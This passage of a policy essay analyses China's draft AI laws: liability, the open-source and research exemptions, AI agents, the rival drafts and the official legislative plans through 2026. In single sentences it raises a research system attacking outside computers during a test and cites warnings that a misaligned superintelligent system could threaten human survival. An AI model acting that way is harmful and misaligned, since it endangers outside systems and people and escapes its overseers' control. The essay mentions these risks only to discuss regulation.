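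The patients can sue the app's operator, and they can also collect from Yunshan because it knew about the unlicensed service and did nothing. Their claim against Yunshan would be weaker if the operator had held a licence and the model had made a mistake, because Article 90 depends on knowledge of "illegal activities". They might then argue under Article 85 that Yunshan's own critical AI had harmed them, and Yunshan would have to prove that it was not at fault. The draft doesn't explain how the two articles relate to each other.

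### The exemptions for research and open source

If Yunshan had given its model away under an open-source licence, it would have owed none of these duties for the model. Article 95 excludes free and open-source AI from the whole law, along with scientific research and personal or family use. It leaves military AI to separate rules from the Central Military Commission. Article 90 exempts providers of open-source foundation models from joint liability, whether or not the model is free. A paid open-source model could therefore still count as critical AI, even though its provider would be exempt from joint liability.

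Han Xuzhi gave the main reasons in the symposium. Without the research exemption, he argued, many university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties before they had anything to offer the public. He used purpose and outcome to separate pure research, which is exempt, from work meant to produce a product or service for others. On open source, he argued that developers cannot effectively control what strangers do with a published model, and that extra duties would damage a community the industry depends on.

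Zhang and Cheng added an economic argument, describing China as a leading country that is still catching up. Cheng warned that uniform regulation would slow it further. She also reported that small companies generally know little about the current rules, so treating all firms alike could favour large ones. Zhang quoted Premier Li Qiang's remark that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. On this view, the exemptions and the narrow class of critical AI let regulators focus on the systems that matter most.

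Because a developer loses control of a model after publication, as Han rightly says, the period before publication is the last good opportunity to check it, and Article 95 removes the duty to assess it then. Cheng's concern for small firms supports relief based on size, but the exemption covers free models regardless of the developer's size. The drafters could have kept the assessment for the most capable open models and still spared their developers liability for other people's misuse. At the Hong Kong dialogue, Shen Weixing described a more limited exemption, with an exception for intent and gross negligence, but neither Article 90 nor Article 95 contains that exception.

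Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, objects in principle to special treatment for open source. He argues that it revives a discredited idea that charities should be immune from lawsuits, and that ordinary tort law does not excuse people for causing harm because they gave something away. The objection is strong against a defence based on generosity but weaker against Han's, which relied mainly on the developer's lack of control. A court could, however, take that lack of control into account when deciding whether the developer had been careless.

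The research exemption has a similar weakness. A company could train a very capable model purely to study it and owe no assessment until it began turning the model into a product. The draft would not cover any danger from the experiments, such as a system attacking outside computers during a test.

### AI agents

The draft has no article on AI agents. In her July 2026 interview with The Paper, Zhang said that liability should depend first on what the person had authorised the agent to do. She would distinguish limited or temporary permission from general or continuing permission according to the setting, the type of act and the level of risk. Where a law or contract provides for it, the person using the agent would bear the legal effects of any act within valid authority. For example, someone who told an agent to buy a train ticket for under RMB 500 would be bound by that purchase, but a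 holiday package for RMB 5,000 would fall outside the agent's authority.

Zhang treats compensation for damage separately and would have several parties share it. The draft gives no separate role to one of them, the deployer that puts an agent into service. When an agent exceeds its authority, she would ask whether the companies had set risk limits, built in a way to block it, and required a second confirmation or human intervention for high-risk acts. In the ticket example, a provider that let the agent spend ten times the limit without asking again would be hard to excuse. Under Article 86, a provider could already have to pay compensation if it had breached a duty in the draft. But no article requires a second confirmation, so a court would have to derive that duty from the general provisions on safety and human supervision.

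## One AI law or many: Zhang's argument, the rival drafts and legislation up to 2026

In her 2024 article on what kind of AI law China needs, Zhang argued that the law should aim to promote development and be designed around people's interests. She wanted a statute of "general provisions" (总则式), with detail to follow in stages. The term recalls the opening part of a Chinese legal code, which states the principles that later parts build on. Chinese legislators worked in this order on the Civil Code, enacting its general part in 2017 and the complete code in 2020.

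One of her reasons was that nobody can predict how AI will develop. A statute written around the chatbots of 2024 could soon be outdated, while principles and a division of responsibilities should last longer. She also thought the law had to help China compete internationally over rules, and could draw on China's internet legislation and foreign legal models. The drawback of a law based on principles is that companies have to wait for details, such as the missing size threshold for critical AI.

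### How general the law should be

The scholars' draft is more specific than that theory implies. It sets deadlines in working days, specifies fines and has separate articles for hospitals, courts and self-driving cars. In the Beihang symposium, Cheng Ying preferred a law that was "coarse rather than fine" (宜粗不宜细). She would have left road testing and liability for medical AI to laws for those industries.

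Zheng Zhifeng defended the chapter on special uses because it gives later legislators a starting point in each field. But he warned against expecting one AI law to solve every problem, since even the Civil Code leaves many questions unresolved. He would write settled practice into the statute and leave unsettled matters, such as property rights in data, to other laws. Han Xuzhi argued, however, that if legislators simply split the subject into separate laws on algorithms, computing power and data, the AI law would lose its purpose and become hard to distinguish from internet law.

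The drafters also differed over emphasis. Zhao Jingwu, writing with the Beihang researcher Zhou Ruijue, said that scholars often overlook the law's first aim, promoting innovation. The two wrote that the market can fail to do this when a company has no close competitors and so has little reason to improve its product, or when early entrants block later ones from resources that everyone needs. Yang Jianjun wanted safety written into the law as both a purpose and a basic principle. He would also have banned certain uses, including systems that monitor people's emotional state at work or school. The scholars' draft has room for both views because it combines support for industry with safety duties. The disagreement would matter more when officials had to decide, for example, which precautions are proportionate to a risk.

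### A licensing list and a single authority

Zhou Hui of CASS's Institute of Law leads the group behind the rival Model AI Law. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), an English translation of the first version, attributes it to a CASS research group on AI ethics review. Zhou explained version 2.0, from April 2024, in the symposium. Anyone who wanted to develop or provide AI on a "negative list" would first need a licence. Providers of other AI would only have to file with the authority, once they had a certain number of users. Companies that only did research and development outside the list would not have to file.

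Under the scholars' draft, the invented company Yunshan could release its model on 1 March and learn on 5 July that the model was critical AI. The Model AI Law would instead require Yunshan to get a licence before developing the model, if the list covered models of that kind.

Zhou defended the list partly as a help to business. He argued that if a law sorts AI into risk levels by unclear criteria, companies cannot plan and their compliance costs rise. Licensing also improves safety because officials can stop a project before it harms anyone, including during development, when the research exemption in the scholars' draft might leave a company with no duties.

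Officials would have to list dangerous activities before seeing much of the damage, so the lack of data on AI harms, which Zhang mentioned at the Hong Kong dialogue, is an even greater problem here. If they listed too many activities, companies would queue for permits, and any dangerous activity they missed would require at most a filing. Designation after release burdens most companies less and lets regulators see how people use a product. That works for harms that build up slowly and can be undone, but not for a model that could do serious damage in its first weeks.

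Zhou also wanted one national authority for AI. He worried about "nine dragons governing the waters" (九龙治水), a Chinese phrase for several agencies managing the same thing. The authority would write rules, organise standards, arrange technical monitoring and audits, and set up an expert ethics committee. It could also employ the specialists needed to test a foundation model, so that a dozen ministries would not each have to recruit their own.

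Existing departments know their own fields. A health regulator, for example, understands hospitals better than a new AI office would. Using existing departments also avoids a fight over which ministries would lose powers to a new office, which can delay a bill before it reaches the legislature. Cheng pointed out that the EU and Spain had both created new AI bodies, but she did not ask for one in China. The case for a single authority is strongest for foundation models, because their uses cut across departments.

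Version 3.0 appeared on 29 March 2025 at a forum held by a research association of the China Law Society, Legal Daily reported. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, still bases licensing and registration on a negative list and calls for supervisors with technical expertise. AI Safety in China found few changes to the safety provisions apart from new protection for whistleblowers. Article 70 would let insiders report major dangers or a deliberately distorted security assessment, and would penalise employers who retaliated. Such a rule would also be useful in the scholars' draft, which relies on self-assessment.

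Other changes favour developers. Article 21 would let them train open-source models on copyrighted material from the internet unless the creator opts out, and Article 81 would shield companies from copyright liability under certain conditions. The government would also have to review its rules and change those that hinder innovation or weaken safety.

Zhou went further on extreme risks in a later essay, which AI Safety in China summarised in late 2025. He cited scientists' warnings that a misaligned superintelligent system could threaten human survival. He proposed that, once China had a comprehensive AI law, a further measure should let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. He wanted strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse. The power would fill the gap in Article 77 of the scholars' draft, which does not expressly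 require work on a dangerous system to stop.

Zhou and Zhang do agree on a good deal. Both co-wrote a 2025 article in *Science* with staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to AI Safety in China, the group wanted China to harmonise and simplify its existing rules, possibly through a consolidated AI law. They approved of the exemptions for research and open-source models but suggested "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced models.

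### The Nanjing and Zhejiang drafts

On 9 April 2026 scholars at Nanjing University Law School, led by Chen Kun, published an "AI Basic Law 1.0". It is 13 pages long, while the two earlier drafts are about 30 pages each, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Chen had previously argued for four parallel laws: a basic law and separate statutes on risk, innovation and public-sector use of AI. The new draft is the first of these, and in form it is closer to Zhang's idea of general provisions than her own group's 96-article draft is.

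The Nanjing draft would nevertheless ban several uses of AI outright, including the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance (Article 25). Article 26 classes AI as high-risk if people use it in fields such as hiring, lending or policing, or if its capabilities could cause systemic risk. Unlike the scholars' draft, the Nanjing draft also gives deployers their own duties.

Four law and legislation institutes, three of them at Zhejiang University, published the newest draft in October 2026. Caixin reported that it deals with questions such as whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, who is responsible for a chatbot's errors, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can collect evidence. Scholars told Caixin that it also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and the burden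 on small firms. Two years earlier, Cheng had reported similar complaints about overlapping reviews and the burden on small firms.

### The official plans

None of these groups controls the timetable. The State Council's 2023 and 2024 work plans mentioned a draft AI Law that the council was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee. The 2025 plan no longer mentioned the law by name.

| Year | State Council's plan | Standing Committee's plan |
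|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Prepare to submit a draft AI Law | Legislative projects on AI's healthy development |
| 2025 | Advance legislative work for AI's healthy development | Research and drafting on AI's healthy development, with review as circumstances allow |
| 2026 | Speed up comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development | Same wording on AI as in 2025 |

The 2025 change affected substance as well as wording. The annex to the State Council's plan, *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, lists 16 bills for submission that year and 25 in preparation, with no AI law in either group. The Standing Committee's plan, *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划*, puts AI in its third and least urgent category, behind bills already under review and bills due for a first reading.

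Zhang replied in essays for *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily*, which AI Safety in China summarised. She argued that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints and that the approach was evolving rather than stalling. In her view, AI required changes across the legal system. Legislators could add AI provisions to laws they were already revising, and she suggested using the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law to deal with assisted driving. Agencies could also issue "small, fast, and targeted" rules, and a comprehensive law could follow.

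Later events have only partly supported her. The Standing Committee added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. But amending existing laws can also be slow. *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) again lists the Road Traffic Safety Law for a first reading, which was due in 2025.

Zhang also changed her position on open-source AI in May 2025. In an essay with He Jiaxin, a colleague at CUPL, she still supported exemptions from liability but attached conditions, AI Safety in China reported. The developer could not make money from the model and would have to publish more than its parameters, disclose its data sources, publish a risk assessment and fix vulnerabilities that users reported. A developer that met these conditions might be excused from duties such as algorithm registration. The conditions address part of the criticism of Article 95, although developers would struggle to monitor or repair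 copies already in circulation.

Official language on AI legislation became more ambitious during 2026. In March, the Standing Committee's work report promised only to strengthen research on such legislation, Global Times reported. The justice minister, He Rong, likewise spoke of faster research, but promised regulations on airspace management that year, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The State Council's plan, published on 11 May, called for faster progress on "comprehensive" AI legislation. It also called for rules on important uses and on shared elements such as data, computing power and algorithms, Legal Daily reported. The Standing Committee's plan, published the same day, left AI in the third category.

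The strongest statements have come from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. According to the technology site IT Home, its spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised on 31 July to speed up the legislative process for the AI Law, a name the 2025 plan had dropped. *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, quoted him as hoping for an approach to AI governance with Chinese characteristics.

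On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation to form the main structure of its AI law. Caixin reported that she also promised narrower rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, along with safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life of an AI system.

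These statements show renewed interest in a broad law, but not that one is close. The NDRC does not decide when the Standing Committee reviews a bill. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, noted that no official draft had been published. The officials also did not settle the scholars' main disagreements, including whether risky AI needs a licence and which body should supervise it.

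### A system of laws

In her July 2026 interview with The Paper, Zhang said that AI legislation is a system, not a single law, and that it was unrealistic to solve every problem in one statute. She argued that a high-ranking law should establish the basic principles and main concerns now, and that later laws could deal with particular elements and uses as the technology changed. Her 2024 article had proposed the same structure, but in the 2025 essays she had accepted passing small rules first and the comprehensive law last.

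In April 2026 she praised that order in *Progressive AI regulation*, an essay for China Daily. She wrote that regulators had done well by responding to visible problems, such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and AI companions, and that good governance may depend less on "a unified grand design" than on learning from experience. But she described this approach as a stage on the way to a higher-level legal framework.

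The approach is weak against harms that are rare but severe, because regulators who wait for "concrete and observable risks" may not act until after a disaster. Zhou's proposed power of suspension is meant for such cases, and a law would have to authorize it beforehand.

Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same CASS institute as Zhou, would legislate by sector first and pass a single AI law when conditions were ripe. He told Legal Daily in July 2026 that small, quick rules had already dealt with practical problems such as the misuse of facial recognition. He argued that AI differs so much between industries that a law covering all of them might consist of empty principles, and that court cases and local experiments could meanwhile provide material for a national law.

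He judged readiness by whether legislators understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how well current regulation works. These are sensible tests, but the technology keeps changing, so opponents of a law could always say that legislators had not met them.

Zhi's own priorities make it harder to postpone a general law. He wants clear rules within the next three to five years on data ownership and on the responsibilities of developers, providers and users. These questions arise in every sector. He also wants to move algorithm filing and security assessment from departmental rules to higher-level legislation, which could be a large part of an AI statute.

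Dai Xin, a vice dean of Peking University Law School, took a position closer to Zhang's in the same interview. He wanted legislation to focus on a framework setting out the values AI companies must respect, who decides each kind of question, and by what procedure. Others opposed any such law for now. AI Safety in China reported that two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were not ripe or that a systematic AI law was inadvisable, because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Zhou, who wants a comprehensive law soon, has acknowledged that Chinese lawyers do not agree on whether one is needed.

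### Rules that arrived by other routes

Binding rules now cover several subjects in the scholars' draft, and the closest match is on content labelling. Article 48 of the draft would require labels on AI-generated content, and in 2025 China issued the Measures for the Labeling of AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, with supporting national standards. Zhang traces the measures to China's 2022 rules on deep synthesis, the technology behind deepfakes, which already required providers to label synthetic content. The draft and the 2025 measures are probably similar because both built on those rules, not because the drafters influenced the measures.

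The Standing Committee adopted a revised Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025. Its new Article 20 directs the state to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The scholars' draft covers all of this at much greater length. Wang Xiang, spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, described the revision as a response to the challenges AI creates online and a way to promote its healthy development, according to China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025).

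Article 20 places no new duties on developers, as AI Safety in China pointed out. But it mentions AI governance in a national statute, and Legal 500 considered this a legislative basis for later AI rules. Ministries might rely on it when they impose new duties.

In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued final rules on ethics review. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they begin, and certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts. Zhang had written in 2024 that the scholars' draft placed ethics review first among its principles. China already had trial measures on ethics review in science and technology when the symposium appeared, so here too there was an earlier official source. The new rules apply to university research, which the draft would exempt.

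The scholars' draft also overlaps with existing rules on AI companions. It includes social robots among its special uses, while the rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction. They ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for users under 14.

Resemblance does not prove influence in any of these cases. Better evidence would be a record of officials taking a provision from the draft, or a binding rule that copied something found only there. The draft's more distinctive ideas include the category of critical AI and the rule that providers of critical AI must prove they were not at fault. The labelling measures, Article 20, the ethics rules and the rules on AI companions contain neither.
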